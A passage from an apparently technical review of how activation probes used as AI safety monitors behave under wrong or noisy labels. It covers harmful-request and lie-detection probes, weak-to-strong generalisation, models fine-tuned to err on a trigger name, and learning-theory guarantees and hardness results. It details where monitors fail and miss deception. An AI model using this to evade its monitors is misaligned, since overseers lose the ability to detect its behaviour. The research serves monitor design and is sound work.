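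On the biology tests, this raised recall at a false-positive rate of 1% by 35.55% relative to strong streaming probes. On general high-stakes conversations, it improved on the probe of Cunningham and colleagues by only 0.3 to 1.1 points in area under the curve on a logarithmic scale. Because the windows overlap, one token with an extreme score raises the scores of 16 windows, so requiring eight windows doesn't guarantee that eight different words support the alarm. The penalty on harmless exchanges deals with such spikes more directly.

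### Wrong labels or narrow data

A training set that is too narrow could also cause all of these failures, even if its labels are correct. Suppose the training set in the vocabulary example contains only harmful texts with sensitive vocabulary and harmless texts without it, in equal numbers. The mean difference then tilts 45 degrees towards vocabulary.

Adding harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary reduces the tilt to 27 degrees if there are as many of them as of each other kind of text and their labels are correct. If the labeller marks 40% of them as harmful, the tilt falls only to 41 degrees, and if the labeller marks all of them as harmful, it rises to 63 degrees. More varied data therefore helps only if the labels on the new texts are mostly right. A developer can tell the two causes apart by training the probe with these texts twice, once with the usual labels and once with carefully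 checked ones.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* provides evidence that probes trained on narrow data can learn more than a list of words. Its probes for harmful requests were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. On types of prompt absent from the training data, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best classifier that used only the text had 0.728.

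The probes did much worse on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts on sensitive topics, with AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. On this test, they flagged 59% to 81% of harmful prompts, 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The study also cites work by Cheng Wang and colleagues, whose probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and typical phrasing and did no better than a classifier that counts words.

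Wrong training labels are an unlikely explanation here, because the XSTest prompts were written as contrasts and their labels are mostly obvious. The training set was very small, though, with 450 prompts for probes with 3,584 to 5,120 weights. Some of the apparent false alarms may be errors in the test labels, since the benign labels in OR-Bench came from a moderation procedure. The two datasets also define the positive class differently, as prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse in XSTest and as toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

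Narrow training data is a less convincing explanation for the streaming probes' false alarms. He and colleagues point out that these persisted even though Cunningham and colleagues had trained on a large amount of harmless text from the relevant fields. They instead blame the way the training objective combines token scores. Wrong labels could also contribute, because each token inherits the label of its whole exchange. He and colleagues did not test these two explanations separately, and nobody seems to have measured how much wrong labels add to a deployed monitor's false alarms.

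### When a probe does better than its labeller

In the first row of the table, 10% of the training labels are wrong, but the logistic regression classifies every text correctly. A probe can do better than its labeller if the labeller is right more often than not about every kind of text. Whether the mean-difference probe does better also depends on how strongly the activations represent the true concept compared with the property that misleads the labeller.

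Suppose harm moves its entry between −3 and 3, while vocabulary moves its own entry between −1 and 1. With the same 40% error rate, vocabulary affects the score only 1/36 as much as harm does, compared with a quarter as much when both entries have the same range. If vocabulary has the larger range instead, it affects the score 2.25 times as much as harm. Harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary then score above harmful texts without it, and AUROC falls to 0.75, although 90% of the labels are still correct. Range also matters for penalised logistic regression, because a small weight on a large entry adds little to the penalty. Without a penalty, a larger range gives no advantage, because logistic regression can give an entry with a small range whatever weight best fits the labels.

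Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the best-known case for optimism about such labels. They trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, whose errors depend on the content of each example. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{strong model on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels}-\text{weak model}} .$$

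When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels on language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse when models predicted which chatbot responses people would prefer. These main results come from fine-tuning entire models, which can change their activations, whereas a monitoring probe is trained on fixed activations.

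Burns and colleagues also say their results may be too optimistic. Their strong models may have had no ready-made representation of a weak model's mistakes, which made those mistakes difficult to imitate. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, including how people misjudge things, so human mistakes may be easier to imitate. Probes could already have this problem, because whether a text *sounds* harmful seems easy to read from activations, and a hurried annotator is likely to judge by that.

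Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. On prompts without "Bob", the labels fit both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give, so they don't determine which one a probe learns to follow. On prompts with "Bob", where the two differ, linear probes on the middle layers usually followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

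At later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. Jayabahu similarly found that probes which ranked rival trials backwards at the last layer ranked them perfectly at some earlier layer. Middle layers therefore seem safer when a developer can't separate the two concepts in the training data. This may not hold for all deception probes, since the choice of layer made little difference in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments. Both sets of probes were trained on correct labels that fit two concepts. Labels with actual errors are harder to overcome, because they fit the labeller's rule better than the true concept.

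*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed small image-style networks trained on labels from a simpler network. With plenty of data, the larger network corrected the simpler one's errors early in training, but further training could undo the improvement. Something similar should happen with probes. The first step of gradient descent moves a probe's weights roughly along the difference between the class means, which favours strongly represented concepts, while later steps fit the labeller's errors more closely. If so, stopping early or using a strong penalty should help against systematic errors as well as random ones, but only if the activations represent the true concept more strongly than the labeller's rule.

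*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its statistical framework, brief training on weak labels does not converge on the true function. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between models trained on weak labels and those trained on correct ones, and warns that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the test data differs from the training data. It proposes using the model's internal activations to decide which labels to trust.

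### Whether the labels identify belief at all

Even perfectly accurate labels may identify the wrong thing for lie detection. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023) that existing probes fail to generalise and are unlikely to measure what a model believes, a view Jayabahu summarises in a review of related work.

When a probe is trained on statements labelled true or false, it is hard to rule out that it learned something other than truth. On well-known facts, the labels also match what most people say, what an encyclopaedia contains and, if the model has beliefs, what the model believes. A probe that learned any of these would do well on the test set.

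Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by adding examples for which the alternatives predict different labels. Bürger and colleagues (2024), cited by Jayabahu, found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements also depended on whether a statement was affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two. But researchers have to think of each alternative and find correctly labelled examples that exclude it. To exclude everything except belief, a developer would need to know what the model believes and have examples on which that belief differs from the facts, from common opinion and from the model's own output.

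Cooney and colleagues came closest to this with their belief-verified models, on which activation probes did poorly. Yet across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the same kinds of detector got better at spotting instructed lies as the models became more capable. Better performance on instructed lies, which are easy to label, therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned to detect belief.

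## Guarantees for linear classifiers under random label errors

Logistic regression finds the same direction despite random label flips if the activations have a suitable distribution. Learning theorists look for methods that work for every input distribution and run in a reasonable time. Such methods exist for random label errors, but ordinary logistic regression isn't one of them.

### What a guarantee promises

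Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explain the form of a guarantee using the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. The customs service might accept a rule that misjudges up to 20% of travellers, and want to be 98% sure that one training period produces such a rule. In general, with enough examples, the error is guaranteed to be at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample. The error is the share of new examples on which the rule differs from the true label, even if the training labels were noisy.

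A linear probe classifies as positive every point on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a halfspace. The classical results assume that some halfspace contains every truly positive example and no truly negative one, so the flipped labels are the only obstacle. This assumption is often false for safety probes. According to Wu and Wei's formula, for example, an error of about 0.095 remains for true and false statements however many labels the probe gets.

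### Enough information, but a hard search

Angluin and Laird's method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Suppose a rule is wrong on a share $e$ of examples and each label is flipped with probability $r$. The rule disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

$$e(1-r)+(1-e)\,r=r+(1-2r)\,e.$$

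The correct rule disagrees at rate $r$, and any rule with an error above $\epsilon$ disagrees more often by at least $(1-2r)\epsilon$. The sample only has to be large enough to show this gap. With $N$ candidate rules, a standard bound on chance deviations gives a sufficient number of examples:

$$m=\frac{2}{\epsilon^2(1-2r)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

With correct labels, $\frac1\epsilon\ln\frac N\delta$ examples are enough. A probe with 3,584 16-bit weights has $N = 2^{57{,}344}$ possible settings. For 5% error and 98% confidence, the formulas give about 800,000 correct labels, or 50 million labels if 10% are flipped. Real probes need far fewer, because the formulas must hold even for the worst possible distribution. Angluin and Laird also mention a later calculation by Laird that replaces $1/\epsilon^2$ with $1/\epsilon$, which removes most of the difference between the two figures.

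Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels is harder. Angluin and Laird prove that this search is NP-complete even for rules that flag an example only if it has every feature on a list, which means no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Their proof applies only to this approach, so other methods could still learn the same rules quickly.

### Faster methods for halfspaces

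The Perceptron changes its weights whenever it misclassifies an example, adding the activation if the label is positive and subtracting it if the label is negative. When a label is wrong, it can change the weights even though its classification was correct. *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise* (Bylander, 1994) changes the update to use an average over a sample of misclassified examples, plus a correction vector. The bound on the running time is polynomial in the number of features, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest distance between any example and the true boundary. A single text close to the boundary can therefore make the bound very large. The result also assumes yes-or-no features, whereas activations are real numbers.

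Blum, Frieze and colleagues (1998), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Learning Noisy Linear Threshold Functions*, removed the dependence on $\sigma$. They note that linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time when all labels are correct, but noise-tolerant versions of the Perceptron slow down as the separation shrinks. Their algorithm first discards outliers, which are examples that lie much further out in some direction than the average example.

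Kearns (1998) showed in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* that any efficient statistical-query method can also learn from randomly flipped labels. Such a method uses only averages over the whole distribution, each accurate to within a stated tolerance, and these averages can be corrected for the flips. Most known learning methods can be rewritten in this form. Methods for learning parity functions, which depend on whether the number of active features in some hidden set is odd or even, are a notable exception.

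### Why averages can be corrected

Let $g(x)$ be any number computed from an activation, let $y$ be the true label and $\tilde y$ the recorded one, each 1 or 0, and write $\mathbb E$ for an average over the distribution. As shown earlier, random flips give a text whose chance of being truly positive is $\eta(x)$ a positive label with probability $r_0+(1-r_0-r_1)\,\eta(x)$. Multiplying by $g(x)$ and averaging gives

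$$\mathbb E[g(x)\,\tilde y]=r_0\,\mathbb E[g(x)]+(1-r_0-r_1)\,\mathbb E[g(x)\,y].$$

The first average on the right doesn't involve labels, so a developer can measure it directly. If the flip rates are known, the only unknown is the average with true labels:

$$\mathbb E[g(x)\,y]=\frac{\mathbb E[g(x)\,\tilde y]-r_0\,\mathbb E[g(x)]}{1-r_0-r_1}.$$

If a labeller records $r_0=2\%$ of harmless texts as harmful and $r_1=10\%$ of harmful texts as harmless, the number of harmful texts can be estimated from the recorded labels. For example, the labeller might record 196 of 1,000 texts that mention a software exploit as harmful. If all 1,000 were harmless, the expected count would be about 20. Each truly harmful text raises that count by $1-r_0-r_1=0.88$, so the remaining 176 imply about 200 harmful texts. The calculation doesn't show which texts are mislabelled, and dividing by 0.88 increases the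 sampling error by 14%. This increase grows without limit as $r_0+r_1$ approaches 1.

The same correction can fix the Perceptron's updates. If $g(x)$ is one entry of the activation for texts that the current probe doesn't flag, and zero for other texts, the corrected average reflects the truly harmful texts that the probe misses. The Perceptron can then add that average to its weights instead of individual activations.

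### A corrected loss for logistic regression

The training loss is also an average, so developers can correct it and keep using logistic regression. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), look for a modified loss whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for the ordinary losses of a score when the label is positive and negative, and $\tilde\ell_1$ and $\tilde\ell_0$ for the modified ones. The requirement is

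$$(1-r_1)\,\tilde\ell_1+r_1\,\tilde\ell_0=\ell_1,\qquad r_0\,\tilde\ell_1+(1-r_0)\,\tilde\ell_0=\ell_0,$$

where the first equation is for a true positive and the second for a true negative. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-r_0)\,\ell_1-r_1\,\ell_0}{1-r_0-r_1},\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-r_1)\,\ell_0-r_0\,\ell_1}{1-r_0-r_1}.$$

With $r_0=2\%$ and $r_1=10\%$, the corrected losses are $\tilde\ell_1=1.114\,\ell_1-0.114\,\ell_0$ and $\tilde\ell_0=1.023\,\ell_0-0.023\,\ell_1$. A harmful text with a score of 3 has an ordinary loss of 0.049. Its corrected loss is −0.292 if its label is right and 3.117 if its label is wrong. Since 10% of harmful texts are mislabeled, the average corrected loss is $0.9(-0.292)+0.1(3.117)\approx0.049$, which equals the ordinary loss.

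For the logistic loss, $\ell_0=\ell_1+s$ for a score $s$, so the correction simplifies to changing the target values in the ordinary loss from 1 to 1.114 for a recorded positive and from 0 to −0.023 for a recorded negative. These targets overshoot 1 and 0 by just enough to cancel the effect of the flips on average. The corrected loss is still convex (its graph curves upwards everywhere), so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

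Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't require a halfspace to separate the classes. For logistic regression with weights of length at most $W$ and activations of length at most $X$, the average loss on correctly labelled data exceeds that of the best such probe by at most

$$\frac{8}{1-r_0-r_1}\cdot\frac{WX}{\sqrt n}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For typical probes the bound is too loose to be useful. An activation with 3,584 entries of variance 1 has a length of about 60, so with $W=1$ and 10,000 examples the first term is 5.4. A probe that gives every text a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69. The bound is more useful for its dependence on the flip rates, since a developer can offset the factor of 1/0.88 in the first term with about 1.3 times as many examples.

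The correction can backfire when a probe has enough weights to fit every recorded label, because the corrected loss then keeps falling, even below zero, as the scores of recorded positives rise and those of recorded negatives fall. Training therefore needs a limit or penalty on the size of the weights. The correction also requires the flip rates, which a developer has to estimate or tune by cross-validation, as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues do in their experiments.

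They also propose a simpler remedy, weighting the two recorded classes differently. At these flip rates, a text with a 50% true probability of being positive has a 46% chance of being recorded as positive. Giving recorded positives a weight of 0.54 and recorded negatives 0.46 moves the decision threshold to 46%. Weighting doesn't fix the other problem with logistic regression, which is that flips flatten the probability curve into a shape the logistic model can't reproduce. On an artificial dataset with overlapping classes, their methods were still more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

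### A dataset that defeats logistic regression

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, study boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. A linear probe has the same form, with one vote for each entry of the activation. They consider all losses, including the logistic loss, that are convex and smooth, never rise as a correct score becomes more confident, and approach zero for very confident correct scores. For any such loss and any flip rate above zero and below one half, they construct a dataset that a linear classifier can classify perfectly. When the labels are randomly flipped at that rate, minimising the loss on this dataset gives a classifier that is wrong half the time.

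The dataset has two features and four examples, all positive. One is at $(1,0)$, one at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ and two are at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$, for a small $\gamma$. A probe that uses only the first feature classifies all four correctly. With 10% of labels flipped and $\gamma=0.05$, the logistic loss is lowest at weights of about $(2.92,\,3.54)$. With these weights, the example at $(1,0)$ scores 2.92 and the one at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ scores 1.03, but the other two score −0.03, so the probe misclassifies them.

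The example at $(1,0)$ causes the problem. When its label is flipped, a high score produces a very large loss, which keeps the first weight from growing much beyond 2.9. That weight adds only 0.15 to the scores of the other three examples, far below 2.2, the score that would minimise each example's own loss. The optimiser can raise their average score by increasing the second weight, since the example at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ gains five times as much as each of the other two loses. With correct labels, the problem does not arise because the first weight can grow without limit.

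The construction needs a probe without an intercept because, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) points out, a probe with one can label everything positive. Adding a negative example at the mirror image of each positive one removes this limitation, since it makes an intercept of zero optimal. In the mirrored version with $\gamma=0.05$, the probe's accuracy is still at chance, 50%, but its AUROC is 0.75, so its ranking is better than chance. No threshold makes the probe accurate, whereas ranking by the first entry alone gives an AUROC of 1.

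Common forms of regularisation don't necessarily help. Long and Servedio prove similar failures for boosting with early stopping and for boosting with a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights. They also tested three boosting algorithms on 100 artificial datasets with 21 binary features and 10% label noise. A majority vote of the features would match every original label, but boosting with the logistic loss had an average training error of 30%.

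### What makes the dataset special

Long and Servedio fix the loss and the flip rate before choosing $\gamma$. For the logistic loss with 10% flips, the failure occurs only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.057, which puts the easy example at least 17 times as far from the true boundary as the others. With 1% flips, it must be almost 120 times as far. If $\gamma$ is fixed at 0.05, flipping 7% of the labels does no harm. The theorem therefore shows that no flip rate is safe for every dataset, but a given dataset may tolerate a lot of noise. Long and Servedio leave open the possibility that these methods tolerate noise up to a rate that depends on $\gamma$.

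Later papers often cite the result without this qualification. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including a claim that any method based on a convex surrogate loss is inherently unsuited to random label noise. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues' corrected logistic loss is a counterexample, since it is convex and has a guarantee. Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover this loss because it uses the flip rates and can be negative.

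Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the restriction to linear classifiers rather than to the loss or the algorithm. At 10% noise, each of the four examples has a positive recorded label 90% of the time, so a more flexible classifier could give them all a probability of 0.9 and classify them correctly. A linear probe can't do this, because the easy example's score is tied to the scores of the others. However, a more flexible classifier needs more data and memorises wrong labels more easily.

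### The unhinged loss and the mean difference

A developer who wants to keep a linear probe can change the loss instead. Van Rooyen and colleagues propose the unhinged loss, which is $1-s$ for a recorded positive with score $s$ and $1+s$ for a recorded negative. Its name comes from the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, which is the same except that it stops at zero. With flip rate $r$, the average unhinged loss of a true positive is

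$$(1-r)(1-s)+r(1+s)=1-(1-2r)\,s.$$

Flips therefore change how steeply the loss falls with the score, but not which weights of a given length are best. The same holds for true negatives. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply because the unhinged loss can go below zero, so the negative loss from a confident correct score offsets the positive loss from a confident wrong one.

Without a limit on the weights, this loss has no minimum. With the usual penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best weights are

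$$w=\frac1\lambda\Big(\pi\,\mu_+-(1-\pi)\,\mu_-\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positives and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means. If the classes are equally common, this is a multiple of the mean difference. If they aren't, it becomes one once the developer subtracts the overall mean from every activation. The mean-difference probe is thus the answer to a convex training problem that random flips can't disturb. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the unhinged loss is the only convex loss, apart from rescaling and added constants, for which flips never change the order in which the loss ranks classifiers.

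In a test on Long and Servedio's dataset with 800 training examples and 125 repetitions, a classifier trained with the hinge loss had an average error of 15% when 10% of labels were flipped and 42% when 40% were flipped. A classifier trained with the unhinged loss made no errors at either rate.

Least squares, which fits the score to targets of 1 and −1, is also robust in this sense. Its weights are the inverse of a matrix computed from the activations alone, multiplied by a vector that depends on the labels. Flipping labels at the same rate in both classes shortens this vector but doesn't change its direction. Unlike the mean difference, least squares adjusts for how the activations' entries vary together. But on Long and Servedio's dataset with $\gamma=0.05$, it misclassifies the two examples at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$ even when every label is correct.

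### Robust but wrong

Robustness here means only that training on flipped labels makes the classifier no worse than training on correct ones. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows that a classifier can be robust in this sense and still be inaccurate. Its second dataset again has four positive examples, and the probe again has no intercept. With $\gamma=0.05$, one example is at $(1,0)$, one is close to $(0.05,1)$ and two are at $(0.05,-0.1)$. The first coordinate alone still classifies all four correctly, and so would logistic regression trained on correct labels. The unhinged loss gives weights proportional to about $(0.29,0.20)$, which misclassify the last two examples even without label noise.

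The unhinged loss rewards raising an already correct score as much as fixing a wrong one. The example near $(0.05,1)$ has an activation with a large norm, so it outweighs the two with small norms even though they are twice as common. Under the logistic loss, examples well on the correct side of the boundary have little influence, which helps here but also gives wrong labels disproportionate influence.

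Van Rooyen and colleagues' results on ordinary data show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. On one of their benchmark datasets, the unhinged classifier had an error of 19% whether 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped. The hinge-loss classifier's error was 5% with no flips, 15% with 10% flipped and 21% with 20% flipped. On three other datasets, the two classifiers performed equally well without noise, and the unhinged classifier did better when noise was added. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss often gives reasonable accuracy on natural data, and relate it to a classical method that models each class as a spherical Gaussian.

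### When a logistic probe keeps its direction

Long and Servedio's theorem does not contradict Li and Duan's finding that logistic regression keeps its direction. That finding requires the averages of other weighted sums to be linear in the true score, and the mirrored dataset violates this condition. The true score in that dataset is the first entry. When it is −1, −0.05, 0.05 and 1, the second entry averages 0, −0.05, 0.05 and 0, respectively. No straight line fits these four points, so the flips can change the probe's direction.

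Activations probably fall between a Gaussian and this construction. The risk is greatest if some texts are far more clear-cut than the rest and the borderline texts have a feature that the clear-cut ones lack, as in the earlier program-code example. A strong penalty on the squared weights reduces the risk because it moves the direction towards the mean difference. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove this for every smooth loss covered by Long and Servedio's theorem. The mean difference is right on the 2010 dataset, but a strong penalty would do harm on the 2021 dataset. A developer who uses correctly labelled texts to choose the penalty strength should therefore include a mean-difference probe in the comparison.

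## Guarantees when errors depend on the input, and what they leave out for a monitor

The corrections for random flips assume that every text in a class has the same chance of a wrong label. Massart noise drops this assumption: a text with activation $x$ has its own unknown flip probability $r(x)$, which never exceeds a bound $r$ below one half. Enough labels still reveal the true boundary. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, cite a result from 2006 on how many examples are enough. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error with $d$ weights, a developer with unlimited computing time needs, up to a constant factor,

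$$\frac{d\,\ln(1/\epsilon)}{(1-2r)^2\,\epsilon}$$

examples. For 3,584 weights, a bound of 5% and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, that is about 2 million. The hard part is finding the boundary in a reasonable time.

### Why the earlier corrections fail

The earlier corrections work by adjusting averages. If labels are written as 1 and −1, with $y$ the true label and $\tilde y$ the recorded one, the average of any function $g(x)$ times the recorded label is

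$$\mathbb E[g(x)\,\tilde y]=\mathbb E\big[(1-2r(x))\,g(x)\,y\big].$$

When all labels flip at the same rate, the factor $1-2r$ is constant and a developer can divide by it. Under Massart noise, the factor varies between texts. If the flip rate is bounded at 5%, a text whose label is never wrong counts fully, while a text at the bound counts 90% as much. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) shows that the noisy averages equal those of a slightly different collection of texts with correct labels, but the developer doesn't know which collection.

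A 10% change in weights can matter a lot for a classifier that depends on small differences. Removing errors from some texts can even break a method that works when labels are flipped at the same rate for every text.

In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no convex loss is safe in general. For any convex loss that falls as a correct score rises, they construct a dataset that a halfspace classifies perfectly before any flips, but on which minimising the loss misclassifies a share of

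$$\min\!\Big(\frac{r}{8\gamma},\ \frac12\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the distance from the true boundary to the nearest example, with activations scaled to a length of at most 1. With $r=5\%$, a distance of 0.05 gives an error of 12.5%, and a distance of 0.0125 or less gives 50%.

The theorem also applies to the corrected logistic loss for equal flip rates. When set for 5% flips, this loss uses targets of 1.056 and −0.056 instead of 1 and 0, on the assumption that flipped labels will bring the average targets back to 1 and 0. For texts that are never mislabeled, the targets stay too extreme. The loss then keeps falling as scores rise on texts the probe already classifies correctly, and those texts can outweigh others near the boundary.

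### Learning in rounds

Diakonikolas and colleagues also found the first efficient method that works for any distribution of activations. It uses a convex loss repeatedly, each time trusting the result only far from the boundary. For a text with score $s$, the loss is $(1-\lambda)|s|$ if the score contradicts the recorded label and $-\lambda|s|$ if it agrees, where $\lambda$ is slightly above $r$. If the score contradicts the recorded label with probability $e(x)$, the average loss on that text is

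$$\big(e(x)-\lambda\big)\,|s|.$$

The true boundary contradicts a label only when the label is wrong, so its loss is negative on every text that isn't exactly on the boundary. Minimising the average loss therefore gives weights whose average loss is also negative. These weights may still misclassify most texts close to their own boundary, where $|s|$ is small and mistakes add little to the loss. But there must be some cutoff in $|s|$ above which they contradict fewer than a share $\lambda$ of the labels, because otherwise the average loss could not be negative.

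The method finds such a cutoff, classifies the texts beyond it, removes them and trains new weights on the rest. It stops when only a share $\epsilon$ of the texts remains. The overall error is at most about $r+\epsilon$ when measured against the recorded labels. Against the true labels, the guaranteed bound is $2r+\epsilon$, which the paper writes as $2\eta+\epsilon$.

The result is a list of halfspaces with cutoffs, which a monitor would have to try in order. Chen and colleagues obtained the same guarantee with a single halfspace, which a developer could use as an ordinary linear probe. Their method, Filtertron, repeatedly looks for a group of texts on which the current weights do badly and adjusts the weights to do better on it. They also show how to convert any classifier into a single halfspace that is almost as accurate, if the labels satisfy the Massart condition.

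The proven sample sizes are far larger than anyone could collect. For the 2019 method, the number of examples grows as $d^3b^3/\epsilon^5$, where $d$ is the number of entries and $b$ is the number of bits per entry. With 3,584 entries of 16 bits and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, this is about $2\times10^{24}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method may need far fewer examples on real data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

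### Evidence that the bound is hard to beat

An error of $r$ can be much higher than necessary. If labels flip with probability 5% on a fifth of the texts and never on the rest, the true boundary contradicts only 1% of recorded labels, but the guaranteed error is still 5%. Three papers give evidence that no efficient method can do much better on every dataset. Their proofs cover statistical-query methods, a broad class that works from averages over the data.

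Chen and colleagues proved the first of these results for a rule that flags an example only if it has all of $k$ particular yes-or-no features. If the features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, a share $2^{-k}$ of the examples are positive. They showed that getting within $2^{-k}/12$ of the best error takes more than polynomially many queries as the problem grows. This resembles a monitor's task, since a method that never finds the rare positives would miss that error target by a wide margin.

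The result doesn't rule out an error of, say, twice the best one, but *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* rules out any such multiple for efficient statistical-query methods. It shows that on some datasets every such method has an error of at least a constant times $r$, although the best halfspace has an error close to zero. Nasser and Tiegel removed the constant, so the method from 2019 has the best possible guarantee of its kind. Their result holds even if nearly all examples have a flip probability of zero.

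In Nasser and Tiegel's hard datasets, a share $r$ of the recorded labels belongs to the rarer class. Giving every example the more common label therefore has an error of $r$, and no efficient statistical-query method can do better. The many features are products of a much smaller number of underlying variables, and the classes are hard to tell apart because both match a Gaussian on all simple averages of those variables.

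Nobody has shown that activations look like this. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and they may set no meaningful limit at the size of a probe. With 3,584 features and $k=7$, which makes 0.8% of examples positive, Chen and colleagues' formula requires about 25 queries, fewer than any ordinary training run makes.

The hardness results don't apply when errors are very rare. A developer can draw small batches until one contains no wrong labels, then fit a probe to it exactly. If 0.2% of labels are wrong, about one in 1,300 batches of 3,584 examples has no errors. At 1%, the chance falls to about $2\times10^{-16}$.

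### Arbitrary errors

The agnostic model limits only the overall share of wrong labels. *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Guruswami and Raghavendra, 2009) and independent work by Feldman and colleagues showed that even when some halfspace agrees with all but a small share of the labels, finding a halfspace clearly better than guessing is NP-hard. Daniely later showed, under a different complexity assumption, that the problem is still hard for methods that may output any kind of classifier. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* summarises this result.

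These results allow any distribution of activations. Much stronger guarantees are possible for log-concave distributions, such as Gaussians, whose density has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. For these distributions, *Agnostically learning halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2005) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gets within any fixed $\epsilon$ of the best halfspace's error. The algorithm fits a polynomial in the activation's entries instead of a weighted sum, and its running time grows extremely fast as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

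*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives a faster method with a larger error. If a share $q$ of labels is wrong, the error is at most a constant times $q$, provided the distribution is log-concave with equal variance in every direction and the true boundary passes through its centre. The method starts with a rough halfspace and repeatedly retrains on a narrow band around the current boundary. Each round narrows the band and cuts the error by a constant factor. Training can ignore texts outside the band, along with any wrong labels on them, because all the halfspaces still under consideration agree on nearly all of those texts.

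Training once on all the data is much less robust. Awasthi and colleagues say that minimising the hinge loss tolerates a share of errors proportional to $\epsilon^2/\sqrt d$, and that an adversary who can also choose the activations can make it fail above roughly that share. For activations with 3,584 entries and a target error of 5%, the tolerated share is about 0.004%, ignoring the constant.

*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) is part of a line of work on efficient methods that reach the best possible error under Massart noise when the data is well-behaved. The table summarises what efficient methods can guarantee.

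| Wrong labels | Activations | Guaranteed error on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, bound $r$ | any | $r+\epsilon$ |
| Massart, bound $r$ | Gaussian, boundary through the centre | average flip rate $+\,\epsilon$ |
| arbitrary, share $q$ | any | hardly better than guessing |
| arbitrary, share $q$ | log-concave, equal variance in every direction, boundary through the centre | a constant times $q$, plus $\epsilon$ |
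| arbitrary, share $q$ | log-concave | $q+\epsilon$, but very slow for small $\epsilon$ |

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) explains why the constant in the fourth row is hard to remove. It shows that no polynomial-time method can bring the excess error below a slowly shrinking limit, even for Gaussian data and a boundary through the centre. The proof assumes that the Learning With Errors problem is hard, as cryptographers widely believe.

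### Do activations have a convenient distribution?

A probe's activations are unlikely to be log-concave if the probe works well. Suppose positives and negatives are both Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Their combined distribution is log-concave only if their means are at most two standard deviations apart, however rare the positives are. At that distance, the best possible AUROC is 0.92. So if a probe has a higher AUROC, the activations are not log-concave along the probe's direction.

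A boundary through the centre of a Gaussian also puts half of the texts on each side, but a monitor's positives are usually rare. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resources needed for learning depend on the share of the rarer class, $p$. Even without the testing requirement, statistical-query methods need resources of about $d$ raised to a power proportional to $\log(1/p)$, if $\epsilon$ is smaller than $p$. Going from 1% positives to 0.1% makes that power one and a half times as large.

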